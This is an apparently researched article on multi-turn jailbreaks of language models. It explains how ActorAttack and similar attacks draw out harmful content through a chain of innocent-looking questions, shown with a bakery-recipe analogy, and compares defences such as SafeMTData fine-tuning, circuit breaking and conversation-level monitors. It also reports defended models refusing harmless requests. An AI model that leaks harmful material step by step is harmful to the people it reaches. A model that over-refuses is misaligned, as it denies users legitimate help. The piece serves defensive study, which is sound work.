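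WizardLM-2-8x22B, an open model from Microsoft, served as the attacker. It chose the actors and wrote the questions sent to deepseek-chat, a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ren and colleagues aimed for three successful conversations per instruction so that training would cover several routes to the same content.

A judge model then looked for the first harmful reply in each conversation, and a refusal written by deepseek-chat replaced it. Deepseek-chat also wrote the helpful and harmful answers, and no person wrote any part of the conversations.

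### Where the refusal goes

Ren and colleagues decided against putting every refusal at the last question, where the attacker's aim is clearest, because the attack often draws out harmful material before that point. These earlier replies may not fulfil the target request, but someone could still misuse them.

Suppose an attacker asks the bakery's assistant which kinds of rye the mill grinds, what local bakers make with each, which flour goes into the secret loaf, how long its dough proves, and finally what the whole recipe is. The assistant answers all five questions. The first two answers are harmless, but the third gives away part of the recipe, so the assistant should have refused at the third question.

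With the refusal at the fifth question, the example would show an assistant that names the flour and the proving time and then declines to write out the recipe. By then the customer has most of it. The training could even make those two disclosures more likely. For a conversation with questions u₁ to u_k, ordinary replies a₁ to a_{k−1} and a refusal r at turn k, fine-tuning on every reply lowers

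−log p(r | u₁, a₁, …, u_k) − Σ_{i<k} log p(a_i | u₁, a₁, …, u_i)

The first term trains the model to refuse, and the sum trains it to give all the replies before the refusal. If k is 5, those include the replies about the flour and the proving time. A developer can leave them out by training only on the refusal, but the model still has no example of stopping at the third question.

If the assistant refused the first question, it would cause the opposite problem, because the assistant would learn that the mill is a forbidden subject. It therefore needs to learn from the two harmless answers as much as from the refusal.

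Better placement can't fully solve a harder problem. In ActorAttack's algorithm, the judge receives the target request along with the reply, while the model in training receives only the conversation. A judge given a request for the loaf's recipe might mark a detailed answer about local rye breads as harmful. A home baker who asked the same two questions should get that answer, but the model receives the same conversation in both cases, so it learns to refuse both people.

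*MUSE* (2025), which pairs a multi-turn attack with a defence, handles placement differently. Each of its training examples contains the conversation so far, the model's unsafe reply and a safer rewrite, so the model learns to prefer the rewrite. Some examples come from the end of a successful attack. Others come from intermediate turns that the attack's search procedure rates as high-risk because the conversations it explored from that point have an average risk score above a threshold.

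This has two advantages over a single refusal at the first harmful reply. A turn can count as risky because of where it tends to lead, even if the reply itself looks fine. The model is also trained to stop after a mistake. SafeMTData's examples always stop at the first reply the judge flagged as harmful, so they don't show the bakery's assistant what to do if it has already named the flour. But rating turns by where they lead could also mark ordinary questions as risky, and so encourage over-refusal.

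### How the choice of judge moves the refusal

A judge that misses the first harmful reply leaves it in the training data as an answer to imitate, and the refusal comes too late. An oversensitive judge puts it too early. Ren and colleagues' comparison of judges with human annotators gives some idea of how much the choice could matter. It shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

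| Judge | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten human annotations | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 100% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-4o came closest to the human totals. Llama Guard 2 missed many successful attacks, so it would probably have placed refusals too late. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nearly everything and would have placed them too early.

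These figures are only indirect evidence about SafeMTData, because the annotators assessed whether attacks had succeeded, not which turn first became harmful. Identifying that turn is harder. Most people would agree that a full recipe breaks the bakery's rule, but they might well disagree about whether the assistant broke it by naming the flour or only by giving the proving time.

### The release

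SafeMTData has two parts, one for attacking models and one for training them. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the data to test a defence, reports 600 attacks, each an ordered list of about five user questions, and 1,680 conversations. The total matches the count of about 2,280 rows on the dataset's Hugging Face page, last updated on 21 November 2024.

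The origin of the 600 attacks is less clear. By default, ActorAttack produces three conversations per request, which would give exactly 600 for HarmBench's 200 standard requests. But the training conversations were also built from 600 instructions. Wang and colleagues matched the attacks to the training conversations by id number, and they describe each matched pair as sharing an actor and a topic.

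If the attacks come from HarmBench, a developer who trains a model on them and then tests it on HarmBench will be testing it on requests it has already seen. The filter on the 600 instructions doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the training conversations.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives SafeMTData's average length as 5.08 turns, about the same as the attacks. Training conversations that end at the first harmful reply should usually be shorter than the attacks that produced them. Perhaps most refusals come near the end, the conversations continue after the refusal, or the average describes the attacks instead. Counting the turns at which refusals occur would settle this, and would also show how much the data trains a model to refuse early.

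### 1,000, 1,680 or 10,000 conversations

The first version of the paper reports 1,000 training conversations. The conference version reports 1,680 in its main text but still has 1,000 in an appendix.

The larger number, 1,680, fits the released data and the method. Three successful conversations for each of 600 instructions would make 1,800, and 1,680 is 93% of that. A total of 1,000 would average fewer than two per instruction.

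The number of conversations Ren and colleagues used in their own training experiment is less certain. The first version reports results for a model trained on 1,000 conversations, and the conference version for one trained on 1,680. The scores are identical on all five measures that appear in both tables, three of them to two decimal places. Two separate training runs would almost never match so exactly, so both tables almost certainly report the same model. Either the first version gave a rounded or mistaken count, or the conference version gave the size of the later dataset release for an older model.

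Ren and colleagues also planned a much larger release. ecosyste.ms' *ActorAttack* (2024) copies the project's notes from October 2024, which record the release of SafeMTData on 14 October and a promise of about 10,000 more safety conversations "soon". Those conversations don't seem to have appeared. The project's Hugging Face page still has only the one dataset and hasn't been updated since November 2024.

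### What the conversations leave out

All the conversations come from attacks on deepseek-chat, so the refusals are placed where that model first gave a harmful answer. Another model might have given one earlier, later or not at all. Suppose a more cautious model would have declined the bakery attacker's second question. Training it on deepseek-chat's replies would teach it to answer that question and refuse the third. This is an improvement if the second answer is harmless, but it makes the model less safe if the judge missed something harmful in that answer.

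Keeping only successful attacks also makes the sample uneven. If deepseek-chat resisted every attempt at a request, that request is absent from the training data, even though another model might be vulnerable to it. This may be why 120 of the possible 1,800 conversations are missing. The data and the actor trees behind it are only in English.

The most serious gap is the lack of matched harmless conversations. A matched pair might begin with the same questions about the mill. In one conversation the customer would then ask about the secret loaf, and in the other about the mill's opening hours or a flour for beginners. A model trained on both would have to track where the conversation goes, because it could not tell from the actor alone whether to refuse.

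The ordinary answers before each refusal in SafeMTData partly make up for this. Ren and colleagues also mixed the safety conversations with twice as much general material from UltraChat, a large set of instructions and conversations. But UltraChat has no particular connection with the actors in SafeMTData. If nearly every training conversation about a certain kind of organisation ends in a refusal, a model could learn to respond cautiously to any question about such organisations.

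SafeMTData's lack of harmless conversations has already caused confusion. Wang and colleagues needed some to compare with the 600 attacks, and used the questions from the 1,680 training conversations. Ren and colleagues had built those conversations from successful attacks, so the questions are still an attacker's, even though refusals make the replies safe. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call them the benign group and describe the pairs as having the same topic but different intent. A false-alarm rate based on this group doesn't measure how often a defence would interrupt an innocent person.

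*MOSAIC* (2026), a method for choosing safety training data, reserves part of the data for harmless requests. It combines a larger set of multi-turn safety conversations with 8,226 stretches of text for teaching a model which requests it should not refuse, and 9,375 for teaching it to follow instructions. The refusal material comes from prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. This mix gives a developer some control over the balance between caution and helpfulness, but it still doesn't pair an attack with an innocent conversation about the same people and things.

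### MHJ and XGuard-Train

Comparing SafeMTData with two other public datasets shows the benefits and drawbacks of its small size and machine-generated content. MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks) came from the Scale AI study in which professional red teamers attacked models with defenses. XGuard-Train comes from Rahman and colleagues, who developed the X-Teaming attack.

| Dataset | Conversations | Average length | Who wrote the attacks | Source of the requests |
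|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 537 | 5.4 user messages | People | HarmBench and biosecurity questions |
| SafeMTData, training part | 1,680 | 5.08 turns | One attacking model | 600 circuit-breaking instructions |
| XGuard-Train | 30,695 | 5.10 turns | X-Teaming's group of model agents | 10,000 requests from WildJailbreak |

MHJ has less than a third as many conversations as SafeMTData's training part, but people wrote its 2,912 prompts and were free to improvise, so the prompts are less likely to share a formula than questions written by one program. MHJ is better suited to testing than to training. To train on it, a developer would have to add suitable replies and decide where each refusal should go, and training on the many requests taken from HarmBench would make HarmBench unreliable as a later test.

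XGuard-Train was built in much the same way as SafeMTData, but on a larger scale. Rahman and colleagues attacked three models instead of one and replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. The requests cover 13 risk categories. In their tests, X-Teaming's questions varied more than ActorAttack's, with a diversity score of 0.466 compared with 0.288.

The XGuard-Train paper describes its dataset as 20 times larger than SafeMTData, which is roughly right if SafeMTData is counted as 1,680 conversations (the ratio is 18) but not if it is counted as 1,000. Nearly all the difference comes from the number of requests. Both datasets have about three conversations per request (3.1 in XGuard-Train and 2.8 in SafeMTData), so XGuard-Train covers far more subjects but doesn't explore each one in much more depth.

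Adding more conversations to a dataset can't correct a flaw that they all share. XGuard-Train is also machine-made, and *MOSAIC*, which used it for training, still had to get its harmless requests elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues argue that SafeMTData overfits models to a single attack, and their own training results partly support this. A few hundred human conversations, kept out of the training data, could be more useful for checking for overfitting than thousands more from the same program.

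### Publishing material that attackers can use

SafeMTData could help attackers as well as defenders. Someone could send its 600 scripted attacks to a model without planning anything, and the original experiments showed that questions written in advance still work on most models.

The training part carries some of the same risk. It leaves out the harmful reply that the judge found but keeps the questions that led deepseek-chat to produce that reply. An attacker could ignore the refusals and reuse the questions. Releasing only the training conversations would therefore have reduced the risk but not removed it.

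Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their method against commercial models. They argue that people normally use these models through conversation, so researchers need to study the danger to reduce it. As precautions, they shortened the harmful examples in the paper and promised to inform the major developers before publication and to keep the research up to date. The project's notes also restrict it to research use.

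The promise to inform developers is the most useful of these precautions if they had time to respond. But the data went online in October 2024, nine months before the conference, so if "publication" meant the conference paper, developers may have received no warning before the scripts became public. The restriction to research use depends entirely on users' honesty.

Rahman and colleagues make a similar case for XGuard-Train, arguing that determined attackers would probably find these weaknesses anyway, while researchers without a large laboratory's resources need good training data. They require users to agree to terms that limit the data to research and defence. That may discourage careless use, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. The legal position is also somewhat unclear. According to *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026), XGuard-Train's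 public page shows no explicit licence, whereas BeaverTails has one that forbids commercial use.

The argument that attackers would find the weaknesses anyway is fairly strong for SafeMTData, because ActorAttack's code is public and can produce new conversations on any subject. The dataset's fixed scripts save an attacker some effort but add little to what the code provides. They also date from 2024, and developers can train against them or look for close copies. The argument is weaker for the code, which doesn't go out of date in the same way because anyone can run it with a newer attacking model.

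## What fine-tuning on multi-turn safety data changes

Training on SafeMTData makes a model much harder to jailbreak with ActorAttack. It also protects against some other multi-turn attacks but largely fails against X-Teaming, which plans its conversations differently. In the original experiment, the trained model also became worse at mathematics and conversation.

### Llama 3 before and after

Ren and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B by supervised fine-tuning, with two UltraChat examples for every safety conversation. They went through the data three times and used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

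W + BA

apart from a scaling constant, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in this model, has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. This makes the training cheap enough for a single graphics card.

The first version of the paper gives results for 500 conversations and for the full set, which had 1,000 or 1,680 depending on the version.

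| Measure | Before training | 500 conversations | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success rate | 78% | 34% | 32% |
| Crescendo success rate | 24% | 14% | 12% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.94 | 75.51 | 73.31 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 58.54 | 55.49 | 52.44 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.61 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 66.51 | 66.75 | 66.94 |

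The fall in the attack's success rate from 78% to 32% is far too large to be chance. The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects. But the test used the same attack that had produced the training data, and the attack still succeeded on almost a third of the requests.

Crescendo is the more interesting test because the model never trained on it. Its success rate fell from 24% to 12%, but all six attack success rates in the table are even numbers, which is consistent with a test of only 50 requests. If so, Crescendo went from 12 successes to six, which could be due to chance. The 24% is also oddly low and probably comes from a weaker set-up, since Crescendo succeeded on 60% of requests against the same model without the fine-tuning in the conference version's main comparison. This experiment alone is weak evidence that the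 protection extends to attacks the model wasn't trained on.

Going from 500 conversations to the full set lowered each success rate by two points, or one request out of 50. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned most of what it could from this data after the first 500. The same program wrote all the questions, and there are nearly three conversations for each harmful instruction. If Ren and colleagues picked the 500 at random from the 1,680, those conversations would cover about 60% of the instructions. If this explanation is right, more conversations of the same kind would add little, though a different kind might add more. A difference of one request is also small enough that repeating the training with another random seed could reverse it.

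### The cost in mathematics, code and conversation

The fully trained model solved 61 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than the original model did, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. Its six-point drop on HumanEval could be chance, since that test has only 164 problems and the drop amounts to ten programs. Its MT-Bench score, which GPT-4o-mini assigned, fell by 0.6 points. Its MMLU score didn't get worse.

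The model's GSM8K score kept falling after the safety gains had almost stopped. Training on the first 500 conversations lowered ActorAttack's success rate by 44 points and the GSM8K score by 2.4 points. Training on the rest lowered the success rate by another two points and the GSM8K score by another 2.2. Based on these figures, a developer would do better to stop at 500 conversations.

Ren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but their experiment can't show that the safety data caused the loss. Two thirds of the training examples came from UltraChat, and the longer run included more of those too. An early ChatGPT model wrote UltraChat's replies, and training Llama 3 to imitate them may have made it less likely to work carefully through a problem. This would affect MMLU less, because a model only has to pick an answer.

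A control run would settle the question by training the same model on UltraChat alone, with the same adapters and number of training steps, and repeating every test. The control also matters for the safety results, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If UltraChat did so here, SafeMTData had to offset that weakening, and its own effect is larger than the table suggests.

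Rahman and colleagues ran something close to this control, with different models and a different general dataset, Tulu-Mix. They trained one copy of each model on Tulu-Mix alone and another on Tulu-Mix plus SafeMTData. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding SafeMTData lowered GSM8K accuracy from 59% to 57% and left accuracy on MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems, unchanged. This suggests that the general training caused much of the original loss.

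On Qwen 2.5 7B, however, adding SafeMTData cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 33%, while the model's MATH score rose from 15% to 19%. A model that had lost half its ability to solve grade-school problems should not get better at competition problems, so I would first suspect the scoring. The fine-tuned model may have started formatting its answers in a way that the scoring program missed.

### Circuit breaking

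Circuit breaking trains a model's internal representations instead of its replies. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start with two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training, and give both the same texts. For a harmful text x and a harmless text y, the training lowers two quantities:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h(x), h′(x)))

retain loss = ‖h(y) − h′(y)‖

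Here h is the frozen copy's representation, h′ is the trained copy's, and cos is their cosine similarity. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first loss is zero once the trained copy's representation of the harmful text is at right angles to the frozen copy's. The second loss is the distance between the two copies' representations of harmless text, which should stay small.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss, and the weights shift during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss, which disrupts harmful text, and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

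If a customer has talked the bakery's assistant into starting to write out the recipe, the original model's internal state would lead it to write the next ingredient. After circuit breaking, that state is so different that the reply breaks down into nonsense or turns into a refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that this should work whatever attack was used, since the harmful reply is the same in every case. They removed the user's request from the harmful examples so that the training depended only on the reply. On Llama 3 8B, the average rate of harmful replies over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the MT-Bench score barely changed.

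This argument is weaker for conversations, because the representation of a reply also depends on earlier turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Crescendo still succeeded in more than half of its runs against a model with circuit breaking.

### The same data with different training methods

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training on SafeMTData, including circuit breaking. Three of the five researchers also worked on ActorAttack, so this is not an independent check. The team sent the dataset's 600 scripted attacks to each model without adapting them, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies. That may be why ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 8B before this training is 58.5% here rather than 78%.

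Every reported ActorAttack success rate is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which supports the view that the 600 attacks come from HarmBench's 200 standard requests and not from the 600 training instructions.

The table includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a refusal and a harmful reply to the same question and makes the refusal relatively more likely. The last two models learned to reason by training on outputs from DeepSeek's R1.

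| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Circuit breaking, single-turn data | Circuit breaking with SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 37.5% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.5% | 52.0% | 54.5% | – | 23.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 83.5% | 44.5% | 67.0% | – | 77.5% |
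| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 59.5% | 74.0% | – | 54.0% |

On the three models tested with circuit breaking both with and without SafeMTData, adding the dataset lowered the attack's success rate by 20 to 47.5 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the conversations themselves matter, because the training method stays the same. The harmful instructions behind SafeMTData come from the circuit-breaking set, so new subjects probably don't explain the improvement. Single-turn data did little to protect Qwen 2.5 7B, on which the attack still worked for 63% of requests.

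Circuit breaking without the SafeMTData conversations did worse than supervised fine-tuning with them on all three models (attack success rates of 36.5% and 19.5% on Llama 3 8B). With SafeMTData in the training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and circuit breaking were within three percentage points of one another on Llama 3 8B. Circuit breaking did far better than supervised fine-tuning on Mistral and on the larger Qwen model, where attacks still succeeded on more than half of the requests after supervised fine-tuning.

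Circuit breaking with SafeMTData also preserved math and coding ability much better than supervised fine-tuning did. On Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the GSM8K score from 79.1 to 76.2 and the HumanEval score from 59.2 to 54.3, while circuit breaking left them at 78.5 and 59.8. On Mistral, the HumanEval score fell from 34.8 to 27.4 with supervised fine-tuning and to 33.5 with circuit breaking.

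Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate UltraChat's replies, whereas circuit breaking uses them only to keep the model's representations close to the original ones. The results therefore fit the suspicion that imitating weaker text caused much of the damage, although the two methods differ in too many other ways to prove it. Both methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests, so part of the fall in attack success may be due to over-caution.

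The results on reasoning models are a reason not to call either method better overall. Circuit breaking hardly protected R1-Distill-Llama, while supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the attack's success rate. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their representations differently. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered this model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50% to 45%.

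### SafeMTData against XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData with their own dataset, XGuard-Train, by fine-tuning models on each with the same training settings. They used 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train, about eight times as many as SafeMTData has. They then tested each model against both ActorAttack, which had produced SafeMTData, and X-Teaming, which had produced XGuard-Train.

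| Model and training data | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general data only | 44.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SafeMTData | 8.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general data only | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each dataset protected best against its own attack. On Qwen, SafeMTData made almost no difference to X-Teaming, and XGuard-Train made very little to ActorAttack.

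The Llama figures for X-Teaming, 49.1% and 22.6%, come from the paper's text, while its table gives 93.7% and 52.2%. The table's figures come from a stronger version of the attack, with 50 plans per request and ten turns. The 80.5% for general data isn't labeled as coming from that version, so comparing it with 93.7% would make SafeMTData look harmful only because the attack was stronger. The paper's headline claim, a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData, uses the figures from the text.

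XGuard-Train's better average could come from its more varied attacks or from its larger size. Training a model on only 1,680 of its conversations, the number in SafeMTData, would separate the two effects. The Qwen results are consistent with the criticism that SafeMTData overfits a model to ActorAttack.

### Rewarding where the conversation ends

SafeMTData is a fixed set of conversations, so a model that has learned to resist the attacks in them can learn nothing more from them. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) instead alternate between training an attacker model and a target model. In each of three rounds, the attacker holds conversations of up to five turns with the target, and both then learn from the results. Each round uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts help keep the target useful.

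The target's training also judges a reply by what happens later. From some point s in a conversation, the target produces two possible replies, r₁ and r₂. The conversation continues from each to its end, where a reward model scores the outcome for safety and helpfulness. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the training minimises

( (1/η) [ log(π′(r₁|s) / π(r₁|s)) − log(π′(r₂|s) / π(r₂|s)) ] − (R₁ − R₂) )²

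where π is the model before the update, π′ is the model after it, and η controls how far it may move. The bracket measures how much the update favours the first reply over the second. Training pushes this preference towards the difference between the two final scores.

In the bakery example, one reply might name the mill's most popular flour and another might describe rye flours in general. Neither reveals the recipe, but if conversations that continue from the first reply tend to reveal it later, the assistant learns to prefer the second. SafeMTData doesn't provide this signal, because its conversations present every reply before the refusal as equally good.

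Guo and colleagues report these success rates against Zephyr 7B, an open model from 2023:

| Attack | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own final attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

The rates kept falling through all three rounds, whereas SafeMTData's gains almost stopped after 500 conversations. New attacks aimed at the model's remaining weaknesses may improve it more than further examples of the same attack. The models and training methods differ, though, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

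The MT-Bench score stayed at about 6.8, and the score on AlpacaEval, another test of general helpfulness, fell by less than a point. The published results don't include GSM8K (mathematics) or HumanEval (code), the two benchmarks on which supervised fine-tuning with SafeMTData lowered scores.

Guo and colleagues describe ActorAttack and RedQueen as outside the training data. That is only loosely true of RedQueen, which presents a harmful request as an attempt to prevent harm. They taught their own attacker much the same strategy, among others, which was to state the opposite of its real purpose. Their version of ActorAttack also seems weak. It succeeded on 51.5% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 84.5% in the original paper, although the two papers used different benchmarks.

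*SaFeR-Steer*, which studied models that read images as well as text, likewise found that combining supervised fine-tuning on conversations with reinforcement learning worked best. Reinforcement learning on single requests did not work as well, and on one of the five test sets it lowered the score from 18.3 to 6.3.

### Attacks unlike the training data

The results from Lu and colleagues are stronger evidence than the original experiment that SafeMTData's protection extends to other attacks. After supervised fine-tuning, Crescendo's success rate fell from 34% to 8% on Llama 3 8B, from 62% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 40% to 18% on Mistral. RedQueen's fell from 25% to 0.5%, from 39.5% to 6% and from 49.5% to 22% on the same models, in that order. The Crescendo rates are again consistent with a sample of only 50 requests per model, but both attacks succeeded less often on all three models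 after fine-tuning.

Some of this could come from the general caution that made the models refuse harmless requests. The circuit-breaking results have the same problem. Adding SafeMTData to the single-turn data lowered Crescendo's success rate by 8 to 18 points on all three models, but refusals of harmless requests also rose.

Fine-tuning on SafeMTData did not protect against X-Teaming. Besides the Qwen result, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData and found that X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of requests, compared with 85.5% without that training. ActorAttack succeeded on only 21.4% against the same trained model.

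One reason may be that X-Teaming's settings were tuned on a model trained with SafeMTData, an advantage that Crescendo and RedQueen lacked. This makes the test harsh but not unrealistic, because the dataset is public and a real attacker could also train a copy of a defended model and practise on it.

In a smaller test on the SafeMTData-trained model, X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of requests when it had two turns and on 92.7% when it had eight. The training conversations average about five turns, so the model might have been less prepared for longer ones. But a model without this training would probably also do worse as conversations grew, and the test didn't include such a model.

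XGuard-Train seems to carry over better. *TRACE* tested a model trained on it against seven attacks, using 120 requests:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | With XGuard-Train | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 79.2% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
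| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning on XGuard-Train lowered X-Teaming's success rate by 32.5 points and the other six attacks' rates by an average of 30 points. The model had trained only on X-Teaming conversations, so most of what it learned was not specific to that attack. But it still gave harmful content for more than half of the requests under three of the seven attacks. A much simpler defence, a standing reminder in the prompt to behave safely, led to almost the same average success rate (44.0% against 44.4%), though it impaired the handling of harmless requests more.

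TRACE's own training used 4,000 conversations from five of the attacks, all except Foot-in-the-Door and AMA. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to write out its reasoning about the conversation before replying. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for judging the risk correctly and acting on that judgement. This stage halved the average attack success rate, from 29.0% to 14.5%. The finished model scored only 1.5 points lower on GSM8K than the original.

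The two attacks left out of TRACE's training better indicate how it would handle a new attack. TRACE did well on both, but hardly better than STAIR, an earlier method that trains a model to reason about the safety of single requests. Against STAIR, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 24.2% of requests and AMA on 20.0%, which is five more requests than against TRACE for Foot-in-the-Door and one more for AMA. The five attacks TRACE had trained on succeeded on average 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR, so most of TRACE's lead comes from attacks it had already seen. Some of STAIR's resistance comes from refusing a great many harmless requests.

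## Defences that read the whole conversation, and their cost to legitimate users

Developers can also put a safeguard around a model without changing its weights. Safeguards that handle one message at a time do fairly little against questions that look ordinary. A safeguard that follows the whole conversation has cut ActorAttack's success rate to below 5% on several models, but such safeguards also block people with good reasons for asking.

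### Defences that handle one message at a time

Ren and colleagues tried two defences of this kind. With rephrasing, a model rewords each user message before the tested model answers it, which tends to break jailbreaks that depend on exact characters or strange wording. RPO (robust prompt optimisation) uses an automatic search to find text that, when added to the prompt, makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The table gives ActorAttack's success rates.

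| Tested model | No defence | Rephrasing | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

Rephrasing made little difference on GPT-4o. If the test used 200 requests, there were nine fewer successful attacks, which could be chance. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the natural wording of their questions, which is plausible because a reworded question still asks about the same thing. But that doesn't explain why rephrasing lowered the success rate by 24 points or more on the other two models. Perhaps the reworded questions lost some of their connection with earlier turns, and the weaker models handled that less well.

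RPO did better, although half of the harmful requests still succeeded on GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues don't report how many harmless requests the models refused under either defence, so we can't compare the drop in successful attacks with any increase in mistaken refusals.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured how a simpler defence, a standing instruction to behave safely, affected both attack success and refusals of harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 42.5% to 28%, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 7.8% to 17.8%. On Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 40.5% to 37%.

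The protective prompt in *TRACE* tells the model to review everything the user has asked and consider where the requests are leading. It also warns against refusing just because a subject is sensitive, but it still made the model worse at handling harmless requests.

Filters that score each message separately can miss harmful intent spread across a conversation, as rephrasing can. Ren and colleagues tested one such filter, and it rated ActorAttack's questions as less harmful than the direct request.

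### What a safeguard can observe

In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues distinguish the judge in an experiment from the monitor that a company runs on its product. The judge is given the target request, while the monitor has to infer what the user wants from all or part of the conversation. A judge's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would perform.

A monitor with *turn-level* scope checks the current message, the reply, or both. In the bakery, it can catch a customer who demands the recipe and a reply that contains all of it. It can't distinguish a passing question about rye flour from the third step towards the secret recipe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) makes the same argument for checking the history and extends it to documents. A web page that the model reads during a conversation may contain hidden instructions,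 which a monitor that checks only the user's messages will miss.

*Session-level* scope covers the full history of one conversation, which is enough to show that each question has moved closer to the harmful instructions. ActorAttack mostly belongs at this level, though the survey also lists it once at turn level because it adapts to the tested model's replies.

Only a company that keeps the conversation can check it. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies hateful picture stories that users build over several requests. It recommends that the provider examine all the requests so far before generating each new image. A platform where someone later posts the finished story doesn't have those requests, so it has to examine the story instead.

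*Cross-session* scope links several conversations. A monitor needs it when a harmful request is split across conversations, because no single conversation contains enough evidence. It also helps against ActorAttack's repeated attempts. Each attempt pursues the whole target in one conversation, so a session-level monitor has a chance to catch every one, but only a cross-session monitor can detect that the same customer has just had two conversations stopped on the same subject.

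Widening the scope of a defence reduces privacy, because the company has to store conversations and link them to a person, which many users would rather it didn't do. The link is also unreliable where people share accounts or don't use one. No scope covers what a user has learned from other sources, such as a book.

### Following the questions from turn to turn

The main defence in Hu and colleagues' paper is a small filter that considers the whole conversation. They took the idea from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft within safe limits. A controller that reacts only after the aircraft has left those limits acts too late, so engineers define a smaller region from which the aircraft can always stay within them. Hu and colleagues wanted a similar region for conversations, in which no likely next question would get a harmful reply.

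The filter works in four steps at each turn k:

1. A sentence-embedding model computes the embedding of the user's question, u_k.
2. A small neural network combines it with a running summary of the earlier questions: x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k), with x_0 = 0.
3. Another small network estimates how a judge would score the coming reply on the five-point harmfulness scale, and calculates h = p(unsafe score) − p(likeliest safe score).
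4. The filter blocks the question if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a threshold that the developer chooses.

For instance, if the network gives the unsafe score a probability of 30% and the most likely safe score 45%, h is −0.15 and the filter lets the question through. A higher η makes the filter stricter.

During training, another network must predict the embedding of the model's reply from the summary, so that the summary is informative. Training also applies the safety condition one question ahead, except near the end of an attack. With η set to 0 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, looking ahead reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 38.5% to 13.5%.

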